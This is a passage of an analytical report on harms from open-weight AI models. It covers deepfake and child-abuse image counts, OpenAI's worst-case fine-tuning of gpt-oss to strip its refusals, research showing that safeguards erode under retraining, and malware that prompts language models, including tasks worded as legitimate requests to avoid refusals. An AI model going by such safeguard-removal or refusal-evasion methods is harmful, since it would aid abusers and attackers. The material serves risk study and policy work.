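Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, counted files made to imitate real people. They began with Civitai, a website where users share adapted image models and label them by subject. By December 2024 it held 34,439 files labelled "Celebrity", which users had downloaded almost 15 million times since November 2022. Some of the people imitated were not widely known, and one had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. One of the 2,804 uploaders had shared 975 files, and about half had shared only one. The makers had received about $1,500 in tips in all, too little for tips to have been much of a motive.

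The researchers then examined the names and descriptions of 15,349 of the more popular files on Civitai and Hugging Face. Each file adapted either Stable Diffusion or Flux, an open model that Black Forest Labs released in August 2024. The researchers found 2,083 files for generating likenesses of identifiable people, 96% of them women. These made up 7% of the Stable Diffusion files and 29% of the Flux files. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025), a separate survey, found that 33,804 of the 221,304 files on Civitai, or about 15%, were for generating likenesses of real people.

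Downloads don't show what people made with the files. Hawkins and colleagues generated no pictures themselves, for ethical reasons. About 15% of the "Celebrity" files were labeled "sexy", and far fewer carried an openly pornographic label. But Civitai forbade sexual depictions of real people, which gave uploaders a reason to hide their purpose. The count also leaves out anything people made and kept private.

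Uploads of celebrity files jumped in the month Flux appeared. The timing does not prove that Flux caused the increase, but Hawkins and colleagues give a plausible explanation, which is that Flux made better pictures and was cheaper to adapt. Open models could already imitate people by then, so a comparison with existing tools might have suggested that Flux added little.

### Counts of child abuse imagery

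The Internet Watch Foundation's analysts first saw AI-made abuse images in spring 2023. Those images had obvious faults, such as missing or misshapen body parts, but within six months trained analysts could not tell the best AI-made images from photographs. That September the foundation studied a dark web forum where users had posted 20,254 AI-made images in a month. Twelve analysts examined the 11,108 that seemed most likely to be criminal, and judged that 2,978 were.

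The table's figures for 2024 and 2025 come from the Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*, and the latest figures come from Pandey (2026), *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*.

| Period | Where the foundation looked | AI-made abuse imagery found |
|---|---|---|
| One month in 2023 | One dark-web forum | 2,978 images |
| 2024 | All its work | About 7,000 images and 13 videos |
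| 2025 | All its work | 4,586 images and 3,443 videos |
| January to June 2026 | All its work | 6,310 images (videos not included) |

The foundation finds this material through its own searches and through reports from the public, so the totals depend partly on where its analysts look. The analysts cannot see into encrypted chats or private computers. They also record an image as AI-made only when its source or the data attached to the file shows that it is, so they probably miss more as the images become more realistic. AI-made images were only 1% of the 449,298 criminal images the foundation recorded in 2025, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*.

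The number of still images fell by about a third between 2024 and 2025, while the number of videos grew more than 260-fold. Several developers released open video models in 2025, and the foundation's analysts saw offenders start using them immediately. People who had been making still images may simply have switched to video. Analysts placed 65% of these videos in the most serious legal category, compared with 43% of other criminal videos. A few skilled creators make the longest and most elaborate videos, Euronews (2026) reported, although almost anyone can now make simple material.

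Investigators also found abuse images in the data behind Stable Diffusion. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that it had checked pictures in LAION's list, partly by comparing them with digital fingerprints of known abuse images, and found 3,226 suspected cases. Outside specialists confirmed about a thousand. CameraForensics' *The dark reality of Stable Diffusion* (2024) concluded that Stability AI had potentially trained at least the early versions on such material. The suspected cases were about one in two million of the pictures listed, though the search could not have found every abuse image. It's unclear how much these images contributed to the misuse, because the model could combine innocent pictures of children with adult pornography, and offenders fine-tuned it on their own abuse images. LAION withdrew the list and later published a cleaned one, but this did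 not change the models people had already downloaded.

### Victims and schools

Many of the children in these images are real. Offenders have fine-tuned models on photographs of known victims, including a woman whom the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) calls Olivia. She was abused between the ages of three and eight and is now in her twenties. The IWF's *The horror and the heartbreak* reports that a model for making new images of her was available for free. The IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026) describes a dark-web forum that offered 202 such models in December 2025, some of them imitating identified victims, child actors and young sports stars.

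The foundation also argues that viewing AI-made images raises the risk that people will abuse children in person. It cites a Finnish charity's survey of people who used abuse material on the dark web, in which 37% said they had sought contact with a child after viewing it. The survey dates from 2021, before these generators existed, and cannot show that viewing the material caused people to seek contact. There is also no evidence for the opposite claim, that AI-made images keep offenders from doing something worse.

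In schools, the people making the images are often pupils. Hawkins and colleagues cite surveys in which 15% of American high school students had heard of a sexual deepfake (a realistic fake picture or video) of someone connected with their school, and 13% of British teenagers had experienced a sexual deepfake image. In a 2023 case in Spain, 20 girls aged 11 to 17 came forward as victims of "nudify" apps, which turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude, and investigators linked 11 boys to making or spreading the pictures. In South Korea in 2024, sexual deepfakes affected more than 200 schools, universities and military units, and over 80% of the people police arrested were teenagers.

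The broadest estimate comes from a study in 11 countries by UNICEF, Interpol and the child protection network ECPAT. It found that at least 1.2 million children had their images turned into sexual deepfakes within a year. In some countries, one child in 25 was affected. Such surveys measure how common the abuse is but don't identify the software used.

British children can report sexual images of themselves to Report Remove, a confidential service that tries to have the images taken down. It received 420 reports of suspected fakes in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025. The foundation had confirmed abuse material in 268 cases by the end of June, according to the safeguarding board ESCB. CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* cautions that the 420 reports may include pictures edited without AI. Bengio and colleagues write of the evidence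 in general that the harm is well documented, but systematic data on how common and how severe it is remain limited.

### What openness added, and what a closed service did

Before Stable Diffusion, people had faked nude photographs with Photoshop for decades and had used face-swapping programs to make pornographic videos since 2017. But *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff, 2025) describes the open image models of 2021 and 2022 as a step-change, because people without technical skill could misuse the technology too.

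The most direct evidence comes from offenders' own discussions. Dan Sexton, the foundation's chief technology officer, said in 2023 that the foundation believed offenders were downloading open software, running it on their own computers and modifying it, which he called "a much harder problem to fix" (CARE, 2023). *Harm without limits* reports that offenders still preferred open models in 2026. They warned one another against online services, including Grok Imagine, the image generator from Elon Musk's company xAI, because such services keep records that could identify them. Some forums banned members who used these services to make abuse images.

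A closed service can also do a lot of harm, as Grok showed. In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok to edit photographs that other people had posted, to show the women and children in them in bikinis, underwear or transparent clothes. Grok posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, of which about 23,000 appeared to show children. The estimate included images of people in swimwear, so most of these images would not meet the foundation's criminal standard. In January 2026 the foundation also found criminal images of girls aged about 11 to 13 on a dark-web forum, whose users said they had made them with Grok, despite the advice to avoid it.

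Grok required no installation, skill or fine-tuning, and it delivered the pictures to an audience that often included the victim. Its weights were not public. The harm came from xAI's decision to offer the feature with weak safeguards, which a developer can do even if it keeps its model closed.

But xAI could also reverse it. On 9 January the company limited image-making on X to paying subscribers, and five days later it said it had blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothes. Reuters journalists still obtained some such images afterwards, but regulators could investigate the company and countries could block the service, as Indonesia and Malaysia did for a time. Nobody could have done the same to Stable Diffusion at any time since its release.

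Openness therefore allowed people to generate images where no company can observe them, fine-tune models on particular victims, and keep copies that nobody can withdraw. These abilities matter most to committed offenders and less to a teenager who wants to humiliate a classmate and can use an app. Openness may still contribute indirectly to the teenager's case, because the operator of a nudify app can build it on a free model instead of paying to train one. If the app is shut down, the model is still available to other operators.

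### Warnings, prosecutions and laws

Sexual misuse of Stable Diffusion was easy to foresee. Before announcing DALL-E 2, OpenAI had already removed explicit pictures from its training data. In September 2022 the US congresswoman Anna Eshoo asked White House officials to act on Stable Diffusion, partly because people were using it to make pornography of real people. The recognition delay, D, was therefore zero or negative, and the later delay was in taking action.

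| Date | Event | Months after release |
|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | Stability AI publishes Stable Diffusion | 0 |
| September 2022 | Eshoo's warning | 1 |
| Spring 2023 | Foundation first sees AI-made abuse images | 7 to 9 |
| September 2023 | Spanish police investigate the nudify case | 13 |
| January 2024 | Law against sharing sexual deepfakes takes effect in England and Wales | 17 |
| May 2024 | US prosecutors charge a Wisconsin man over abuse images made with Stable Diffusion | 21 |
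| February 2025 | Police arrest 25 people in an operation across 19 countries | 30 |
| May 2025 | US Take It Down Act makes publishing sexual deepfakes a federal crime | 33 |
| February 2026 | Law against making sexual deepfakes of adults takes effect in England and Wales | 42 |
| May 2026 | US websites must remove reported images within 48 hours | 45 |
| Between March and October 2026 | UK bans AI models made for child abuse imagery | 43 to 50 |

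British law already covered AI-generated child abuse images when Stable Diffusion was released. A 1978 act, which Parliament extended in 1994 to pictures that only look like photographs, makes it a crime to make, share or possess such images, however they were produced. But the law did not cover the tools, so in 2023 a person could legally own a model fine-tuned to produce child abuse images.

The government announced a ban on such models in February 2025 and included it in its Crime and Policing Bill, which was still before the House of Lords in March 2026. The bill had become law by October, according to InternetUA's *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми* (2026), a summary of a report in The Guardian. Adapting or distributing such a model is now illegal, and developing one can lead to five years in prison.

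The government also planned to let designated bodies test AI models for the ability to make abuse images. Testing without permission is legally dangerous because a successful test creates an illegal image. The plan does not require developers to have their models tested. In mid-2026 the foundation was still calling on companies to test models before release.

In the United States, the Take It Down Act makes it a crime to publish or threaten to publish intimate images of a person without consent, including realistic fakes. President Trump signed it in May 2025, and the criminal part took effect immediately. Websites had until May 2026 to set up a procedure for removing images that victims report, and the Federal Trade Commission has enforced that requirement since then. The act does not cover releasing or owning a model that can make the images. The foundation counted 45 states with laws against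 AI-made child abuse imagery, but found no federal ban on tools designed to produce it. A federal court has also ruled that the Constitution may protect purely private possession of such imagery.

In March 2026, the European Union had no uniform ban, and its institutions were still negotiating one that would also cover the models. The Internet Watch Foundation was still pressing the EU to act in October, in *IWF urges EU action as more AI child sexual abuse images found*.

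The US criminal law took effect 33 months after Stable Diffusion's release, the duty to remove images after 45 months, and the British ban on tools after 43 to 50 months. These delays would also be the exposure periods if each law were an adequate defence from the day it took effect. But the count of abuse images rose in 2026 while these laws were taking effect, so the exposure has not ended.

### Defences and private copies

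Stability AI removed pornography from the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0, released in autumn 2022. This had some effect, since a user of a dark-web forum complained that the new version made sexual pictures of any kind much harder to produce. Developers of language models have since tried filtering dangerous science from training data for the same reason. The cleaned version was released only about three months after the original, but many people kept using the old one. An early version still had over 3 million downloads a month on Hugging Face more than two years later. Users can also fine-tune a cleaned model on the material its developer left out.

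Hosting sites can make harmful models harder to find. Civitai reported that it had blocked 400 attempts to upload models designed for child abuse imagery and was removing 5 to 10 such models a month. Hawkins and colleagues found no models on Civitai for making photorealistic pictures of children, although thousands imitated women. Civitai later banned every model that imitates a real person. About 5,000 of the banned models then reappeared on Hugging Face, according to *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*. Hugging Face relies partly on users to report such models. Neither site can delete copies that people have already downloaded.

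Websites detect known abuse images by comparing uploads with a list of digital fingerprints, a method called hash matching. The Internet Watch Foundation's *Ofcom tightens rules on child sexual abuse imagery* reports that the British regulator Ofcom now requires more sites to use it, including pornography services. Hash matching works well against old images that keep recirculating, but it can't detect a newly generated image until somebody finds the image and adds its fingerprint to the list. An image that stays on its maker's computer is never checked. Some generators mark their pictures as AI-made, but people can strip the marks out. Investigators must then work out whether the child in a picture is real, which takes time away from children who are in danger.

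In principle, criminal law applies to private copies. British police can charge someone for possessing an abuse image or, now, a model made to produce one, but they first need a reason to search that person's computer. In the operation of February 2025, police identified 273 suspects through a website where a Danish man distributed AI-made images to paying users. Europol, the EU's police agency, said the lack of national laws on such images had made the investigation exceptionally difficult. New laws can remove that obstacle, but people who make images at home and never share them leave no customers, uploads or messages for the police to trace.

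## gpt-oss in 2025: a developer tests the worst case before publishing

Offenders adapted Stable Diffusion to purposes that its developer had forbidden. Before releasing a language model in 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how far people could adapt it in the same way. On 5 August it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b, its first open language models since GPT-2. Its researchers had already retrained the larger model to be as capable as they could make it in two dangerous fields, biology and hacking, and measured the result.

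### Why a test of the released version says too little

Developers of open models have usually estimated the danger by counting how often a model refuses unsafe requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) object that this covers only the version the developer publishes. Anyone who has the weights can remove the trained refusals, and can also train the model further in a chosen subject to give it skills it lacked at release.

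One of OpenAI's tests asks long questions about creating a biological threat, on which human experts score about 20%. The released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained version scored higher than the experts. Someone who saw only the first score might wrongly conclude that the model had no knowledge of the subject.

*The Safety Gap Toolkit*, by Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, defines the "safety gap" as the difference in dangerous ability between a protected model and a modified one. They measured the gap in models with 0.5 billion to 405 billion weights and found that it widens as models get larger. Refusal tests therefore become less informative as developers publish bigger models.

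### The attacker OpenAI imagined

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI imagined an attacker with technical skill, good training software, the ability to collect specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. This attacker could retrain a model like gpt-oss but could not build one from scratch. Shevlane and Dafoe call this the "Goldilocks zone", where people can use a technology they could not have produced.

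The researchers first made a version of gpt-oss that almost never refused requests but kept its general abilities. They then trained one copy further on biology and web searching, and another on hacking exercises. They published only an outline of the method and kept the retrained models private.

Under OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "High" level of danger in biology if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, towards creating a known biological threat. The policy also covers a model's ability to speed up AI research, but Wallace and colleagues left this out of their study because gpt-oss was not close to the High level there.

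They compared gpt-oss with three Chinese open models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, and with OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had judged to be below High in both fields. For the biology tests they used a version of o3 that did not refuse requests, to represent what a determined person might get from the closed service by evading its safeguards.

### Results in biology

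OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the technical description that accompanied the release, and the study give expert scores for four written tests.

| Test | Expert score | How the models did |
|---|---|---|
| Long questions on the stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% | Retrained gpt-oss beat the experts |
| Multiple-choice questions on knowledge that specialists rarely write down | 80% for the experts' most common answer; 63% for an expert better than four in five others | All models scored between the two |
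| ProtocolQA: 108 questions on errors in published laboratory procedures | 54% for the experts' consensus; 42% for the median expert | All models scored below both |
| TroubleshootingBench: errors in 52 unpublished procedures | 36.4% for an expert better than four in five others | All models scored below this |

Retraining raised gpt-oss's biology scores, mostly because the model stopped refusing and got better at using the web. It still trailed o3 on nearly every test. It usually scored highest among the open models, but often by a small margin. It matched Kimi K2 on the multiple-choice questions, scored slightly above DeepSeek on ProtocolQA, and was indistinguishable from all three open rivals on the long questions.

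On TroubleshootingBench, however, both the original gpt-oss and the retrained version scored significantly higher than the other open models. Scientists wrote this test from procedures they had used themselves and had not put online, so a model could not have memorised the answers. This makes a clear lead harder to dismiss here than on the other tests. But Wallace and colleagues did not retrain the other models or give them the same tools, which may explain part of the difference.

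SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, helped run four more tests. On average, the retrained gpt-oss performed about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek with web access.

Published accounts disagree about which model did better on the multiple-choice test. Wallace and colleagues write in the text of their study that the retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point, but OpenAI's model card puts o3 first. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, cites the study but reports that gpt-oss scored 1.2 points below o3. The study used a nearly finished version of gpt-oss and the model card used the released one, so their numbers may differ slightly. But Zhang draws on the study and also puts o3 first, so the sentence in the study is probably a mistake. The discrepancy matters little because the margin of error on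 some of these tests is several points.

More importantly, Zhang's summary includes the study's conclusion that releasing gpt-oss could add new biological capabilities but omits that Wallace and colleagues expected the addition to be small and saw no significant advance on the leading models.

All of these are written tests, and most of their questions are harmless stand-ins for dangerous ones. They do not measure whether a novice could carry out the work in a laboratory, which can only be tested in trials with people. They also do not measure how often a model misleads its user. On a separate test of factual knowledge without web access, gpt-oss-120b got 78% of the questions wrong. A novice would often miss such errors, though an expert might notice them.

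### Results in hacking

The researchers trained the hacking copy on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which the solver must break into a deliberately weak system to find hidden text. They held back a set of professional-level challenges for the final test. On these, the retrained model scored three points below o3, and its gain over the original gpt-oss was within the margin of error.

Wallace and colleagues also tested models on five simulated computer networks, in which an attacker has to link several steps together. Four were easy and one was medium difficulty. They expected a human professional could solve all five, but no AI model solved any of them unaided.

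The model failed mostly because of general weaknesses, not a lack of hacking knowledge. It wasted time on slow commands, misused its tools and gave up on promising approaches too early. Hacking exercises did not fix these problems. A later model that persisted longer and used tools better could therefore become a much better hacker even without hacking training, so the low scores of August 2025 are a poor guide to the models that came afterwards.

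Repeated attempts could also make up for some of the model's lack of skill. The researchers estimated that gpt-oss would solve 75% of the professional challenges if it had 367 attempts at each. An attacker can make that many attempts in private when searching a copy of some software for flaws. Hundreds of failed attempts against a working system are more likely to alert its owner.

### From the scores to the decision

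OpenAI asked whether retraining could bring gpt-oss up to the High level in either field, and whether publishing the model would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. Its internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the retrained model fell short of High. OpenAI also found that on most of the biology tests, an existing open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss, and the company published the weights.

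The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News*, described this as combining an absolute threshold with a relative one. He thought it was the right rule for a company set on open release, provided that OpenAI would have withheld the model if the answers had been different. Outsiders cannot check whether it would have, because both answers favoured publication.

The comparison with o3 is weaker evidence than it may seem, because OpenAI can monitor and withdraw its o3 service, whereas people can keep improving gpt-oss for years. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may have underestimated what gpt-oss can do. Their training sets were fairly small, their hacking exercises included no previously unknown flaws in real software, and their tools were simple. They also did not try to restore the biological material that OpenAI had removed from the original training data.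 Their "worst case" is therefore the worst that a capable team achieved with the methods of mid-2025, and later methods could exceed it.

The researchers compared a retrained gpt-oss with other open models that nobody had retrained, which exaggerates how much risk gpt-oss adds. This makes the estimate of marginal risk cautious, but it doesn't measure how dangerous those other models are. A finding that gpt-oss is about as capable as Kimi K2 is reassuring only if the risk from Kimi K2 is already known to be acceptable.

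### When each developer measures itself against the last release

At first, OpenAI mainly compared gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1-0528, and SecureBio found that the retrained gpt-oss was generally better. While OpenAI was still working, other developers published Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2. OpenAI added both to the comparison, and they were so capable that gpt-oss no longer stood out. This lowered the estimate of how much gpt-oss would add to what was already available, although the model was no less capable than before.

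OpenAI was right that the arrival of two strong rivals reduced the harm its own release could add, because a person seeking such a model could now download another one. But if every developer reasons this way, small gains can add up to a large one. Suppose the first open model scores 34% on ProtocolQA and each successor scores four points more than the last, a gain its developer regards as insignificant. The fifth successor reaches 54%, the experts' consensus score, and the sixth passes it, though no developer has reported a significant advance. This reasoning also gives a company an incentive to let a rival publish first, since the company can then report a smaller addition of its own.

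Wallace and colleagues advised developers to consider absolute risk as well, so that small increases in risk across a series of releases do not add up to a high or critical level. They also expected that, if progress continued at a similar pace, even small open models might reach High. To prepare for that, they recommended researching safeguards that resist retraining and investing in society's defences against biological and computer attacks.

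A fixed threshold would stop the gradual climb. OpenAI has one but has not published the scores that would put a model above it.

### What the outside reviewers could check

Before the release, OpenAI asked for reviews of its method from SecureBio, the computer scientist Daniel Kang and METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11. It added the TroubleshootingBench test, trained the biology model on more material about faulty laboratory procedures, and stated more clearly what resources its imagined attacker had.

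METR (2025) made 17 of the recommendations, six of them urgent. It judged that OpenAI had addressed five of the urgent ones and partly addressed the sixth, a request for clear criteria for the High level. OpenAI first answered that it makes this judgement holistically. When METR asked again, OpenAI said it had set thresholds for biology internally in advance, but it did not share them or explain how it had chosen them.

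The missing criteria matter because o3, the benchmark for the exercise, was close to High. METR noted that o3 had beaten the expert scores on three of four biology tests, all except ProtocolQA. One of those three results, on the multiple-choice test, depends on which expert score is used, because the models scored higher than one (63%) and lower than the other (80%).

METR's review was also narrow. OpenAI accepted only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR did not assess whether publishing the weights was wise. The test did not cover attackers with greater resources than the imagined one. METR gives the example of a biology company that heavily retrains gpt-oss for legitimate work and then publishes the improved weights, which others could retrain again. Open release makes this possible, but a test of one attacker working alone does not cover it. METR worked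 under a nondisclosure agreement and had to submit its account to OpenAI for approval. It removed one reference to an earlier draft at the company's request, but says that it did not change its conclusions.

Zhang argues that developers should specify the attacker's technical skill, subject knowledge, organisation, equipment, money and time before they run any test. The gpt-oss study did fairly well by this standard, because it stated the attacker's skills and budget. But its attacker was a well-funded technical team, while the definition of High concerns novices. Wallace and colleagues reply that a more expert team gives an upper bound on what a novice could gain. That holds if the novice retrains the model alone, but a novice can also download a model that an expert has already improved.

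Zhang also quotes a more general objection from David Krueger, a machine-learning professor, who told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". The gpt-oss study is therefore weak evidence of safety, though better than a count of refusals. In the version published for the ICLR conference, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2026) no longer wrote that the results had contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss. They wrote instead that the results had led them to believe the new harm from releasing it "is limited".

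### How long safeguards last

Worst-case testing would matter less if developers could build safeguards that survive retraining. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that people can undo any model's safeguards with enough further training on enough data, so the realistic aim is to make this expensive.

So far, safeguards can be removed with little retraining. The inventors of a safeguard often report that it withstands retraining on thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. But Casper and colleagues find that when other people attack such safeguards, the best ones last only several hundred training steps. A step is one small adjustment of the weights, and it can draw on many examples at once. Safeguards that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

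These results concern safeguards that developers add after a model has learned the dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tried to keep the model from learning it at all.

The researchers filtered the training data in two stages. Software first searched every document for words on a list, such as "pathogen". More than 90% of the documents contained too few of these words to arouse suspicion and were kept. A small language model, trained partly on documents labelled by experts, then judged the rest. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the main model.

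The researchers then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text (a token is a word or part of one). One model learned from the unfiltered data. For another, they removed every document that the word search had caught, about 8% of the main collection and 9% of a smaller collection used at the end of training. For a third, they used the small language model to put harmless documents back into the smaller collection, which reduced the share removed there to about 5%. All the models had the same design and trained on the same amount of text, so the experiment isolates the effect of filtering better than a comparison of two companies' products would.

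The filtered models did poorly on a multiple-choice test of weapons-related biology, and the researchers found no loss of unrelated abilities. To simulate an attack, they then trained the models on the kind of text they had removed. The filtered models still substantially resisted this training after 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, lasting more than ten times longer than models with the best safeguards added after training.

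That is a large improvement on a low starting point. The attackers used 300 million tokens, about 1/1,800 of the original training text. Casper and colleagues estimate that thousands of training steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, far less than the million-dollar budget OpenAI assumed. They think finding suitable text might hinder an attacker more than the cost of computing, but they are not sure.

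The filtered models could still answer questions about dangerous biology if the researchers gave them a relevant document, which a search tool can find automatically. Adding a safeguard that disrupts the model's internal processing of dangerous topics helped against this. But no combination of safeguards that O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and gave it documents.

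The models in the experiment were also small and weak by the standards of 2025. A larger model might learn more from whatever the filter misses, or work out dangerous facts from harmless text. The filter removed many harmless documents too, because the researchers preferred that to missing dangerous ones.

OpenAI had less success with gpt-oss. It reused a filter from an earlier model and cut several collections of biological text by about half. Wallace and colleagues then compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose data OpenAI had not cut in this way. They trained both to stop refusing, and the two did about equally well in biology. This shows that a developer can truthfully report that it filtered its data and still publish a model that knows the subject well. The result is consistent with *Deep Ignorance*, because O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove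 all of the text on the subject, and a model can learn a subject from half of the available text.

### Unsolved problems and unpublished tests

Casper and colleagues list 16 unsolved technical problems, which they group by stage in the life of a model.

| Stage | Problems | Some of what researchers do not yet know |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the training data | 3 | Whether filtering can remove skill at attacking computers without also removing skill at defending them |
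| Training that resists tampering | 3 | How to stop a model from using dangerous information that it looks up |
| Testing modified models | 4 | Which modifications a test must include, and how to test thousands of models |
| Releasing in stages | 3 | Whether a developer can safely hand out part of a model and keep the rest on its own servers |
| Tracing models after release | 3 | How to mark a model so that the mark survives retraining |

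The first row shows why the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* is of limited use outside biology. A developer may be able to leave out most text on dangerous viruses without making the model less useful to ordinary customers. Leaving out computer security is harder, because programmers need a model that recognises flaws to repair them. Filtering also works poorly for general tendencies, such as a readiness to write insults, which a model can pick up from almost any text.

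Staged release could let developers observe misuse before it becomes irreversible, but the methods for releasing only part of a model are immature. Splitting a model between the user's computer and the developer's slows it down, and attackers may be able to reconstruct the part the developer keeps. Encryption would let people run a model without being able to read its weights, but existing systems can handle only tens of millions of weights, and many open models have billions.

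Few developers report having tried any of this. Casper and colleagues examined the technical reports on the ten most downloaded families of open language models released between January and October 2025, with one family per organisation. Six reports mentioned choosing training data for safety, some in only a sentence or two. None mentioned training to resist tampering or releasing in stages, even though OpenAI had pioneered staged release with GPT-2. Only OpenAI reported testing what its model could do after hostile retraining. The researchers also examined several image and video models commonly used to make deepfakes, and found no such test for any.

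The count covers only published tests, and developers may have run others without publishing them. It ends in October 2025, so the number for 2026 is unknown, although researchers have since tested the safeguards of GLM-5.3. Zhang's April 2026 survey of published safety policies found that most of the companies that described possible attackers developed closed models. Major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax had largely published no such descriptions.

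## LameHug and PromptLock in 2025: malware that calls an open model

OpenAI tested gpt-oss to estimate what a capable team could do by retraining an open model. In the summer of 2025, security researchers found two pieces of malware that used unmodified open models. Hackers whom Ukraine linked to Russian intelligence sent LameHug to Ukrainian officials. The security company ESET announced PromptLock as the first AI-powered ransomware, but it turned out to be a university research project.

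Ordinary malware contains all the instructions it will carry out. LameHug and PromptLock instead contained written requests that they sent to a language model while running. They then executed whatever commands or code the model returned.

### LameHug

On 10 July 2025 CERT-UA, Ukraine's computer emergency team, learned that government bodies were receiving emails that seemed to come from a ministry representative. The attackers sent the emails from a hijacked account and attached a program disguised as a document. According to CERT-UA's *UAC-0001 cyberattacks on the security and defense sector* (2025), the program recorded details of the computer and its network connections, searched three common folders for documents, and sent copies to the attackers.

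CERT-UA linked the attack with moderate confidence to APT28, a hacking group controlled by Russian special services, according to SSSCIP's *APT28 Targets Security and Defence Sector with AI-Powered Software* (2025). Google's analysts had found the same malware in June and named it PROMPTSTEAL. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) also attributes it to APT28, but does not qualify the attribution. PROMPTSTEAL was the first malware Google had seen query a language model in a live operation.

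The model was Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight coding model from the Chinese company Alibaba. It only turned fixed descriptions of simple tasks into Windows commands. A competent programmer could have written those commands in advance, and spyware was stealing documents long before language models existed. Using a model may have made the malware somewhat harder to detect. Security software often recognises malware by fixed pieces of code, and SentinelLABS's *Prompts as Code & Embedded Keys* points out that this method fails when a model generates new commands each time.

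LameHug sent its requests to Hugging Face, which runs open models for customers as well as distributing them, so the attackers did not run Qwen themselves. Customers identify themselves with an access key, and SentinelLABS found 284 different keys in the LameHug samples, all from a collection of leaked credentials that surfaced in 2023. With so many keys, the malware could keep working if it lost a few. It would have stopped working if Hugging Face had cancelled them all, which is why SentinelLABS calls such malware brittle.

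A private copy of Qwen would have removed this weakness, but the attackers did not use one, so LameHug provides little evidence about the special danger of published weights. They could probably have sent such modest requests to a closed service with stolen keys, and the obvious defence was to cancel keys that had leaked two years earlier. The harm is also uncertain, because CERT-UA's notice does not give the number of infected computers or stolen documents.

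### PromptLock and its correction

PromptLock is ransomware, software that encrypts a victim's files and demands payment to unlock them. On 25 August 2025, 20 days after OpenAI published gpt-oss, samples appeared on VirusTotal, a website where people upload suspicious files for checking. ESET (2025) found that PromptLock used the smaller gpt-oss model, run privately, to write code that searched through files, copied some of them and encrypted them. ESET had not seen it in any real attack and thought it was a demonstration or unfinished work.

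Researchers at New York University (NYU) then told ESET that the samples closely resembled their own prototype. They had uploaded the prototype to VirusTotal, Infosecurity Magazine reported. ESET learned this two days after its announcement, according to NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work*, and published a correction on 3 September. PromptLock has no known victims.

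In *Ransomware 3.0*, Raz, Udeshi and colleagues (2025) describe ransomware they built in which an open model surveyed the computer, picked out valuable files, wrote the code to attack them, and composed a ransom note that mentioned the victim's own documents. The researchers used open models because closed services block such requests and suspend the accounts that make them, and because anyone with ordinary hardware can download an open model and repeat the attack.

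The first of these reasons is direct testimony about what openness adds, though closed services don't completely prevent this kind of malware. SentinelLABS found an older program, MalTerminal, that prompted OpenAI's closed model GPT-4 to write ransomware. It relied on an internet address that OpenAI retired in November 2023, so somebody probably wrote it before then, which undermines ESET's claim that PromptLock was the first of its kind. SentinelLABS found no sign that anyone had used or sold MalTerminal.

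The NYU team gave the model one task at a time, worded as a legitimate request, and it refused only occasionally. The team did not retrain the model or use any trick to defeat its refusals. A model can pass worst-case tests like OpenAI's and still be useful to a criminal, because those tests checked for advanced skill in biology and hacking, whereas the NYU tasks needed only ordinary programming.

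But the prototype left out much of what makes ransomware difficult. Raz and colleagues assumed that the attacker already had access to the victim's computer, and they did not try to evade security software, spread to other machines or collect a payment. The experiment therefore did not fully support NYU Tandon's statement that models could carry out complete attacks without the user knowing how to code.

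A malware sample does not show whether its author was a criminal or whether the program ever harmed anyone. The mistake over PromptLock matters more because samples like it make up most of what researchers find. Unit 42's *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026) examined 405 samples with some connection to AI, most of which were demonstrations, security tests or researchers' uploads. Only 12 had turned up on customers' computers protected by Unit 42's parent company, Palo Alto Networks. That count leaves out attacks on victims who use other companies' security software or none.

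### Criminals and states up to late 2026

Ryan Fetterman, a researcher at Cisco's security group Talos, expected a boom in AI-enabled malware after LameHug. About a year later he could find only about nine named families, some of them research projects, according to TechSpot's *Researchers found malware that uses four different AI chatbots to run itself* (2026). He then built a search tool and found about 20 more samples.

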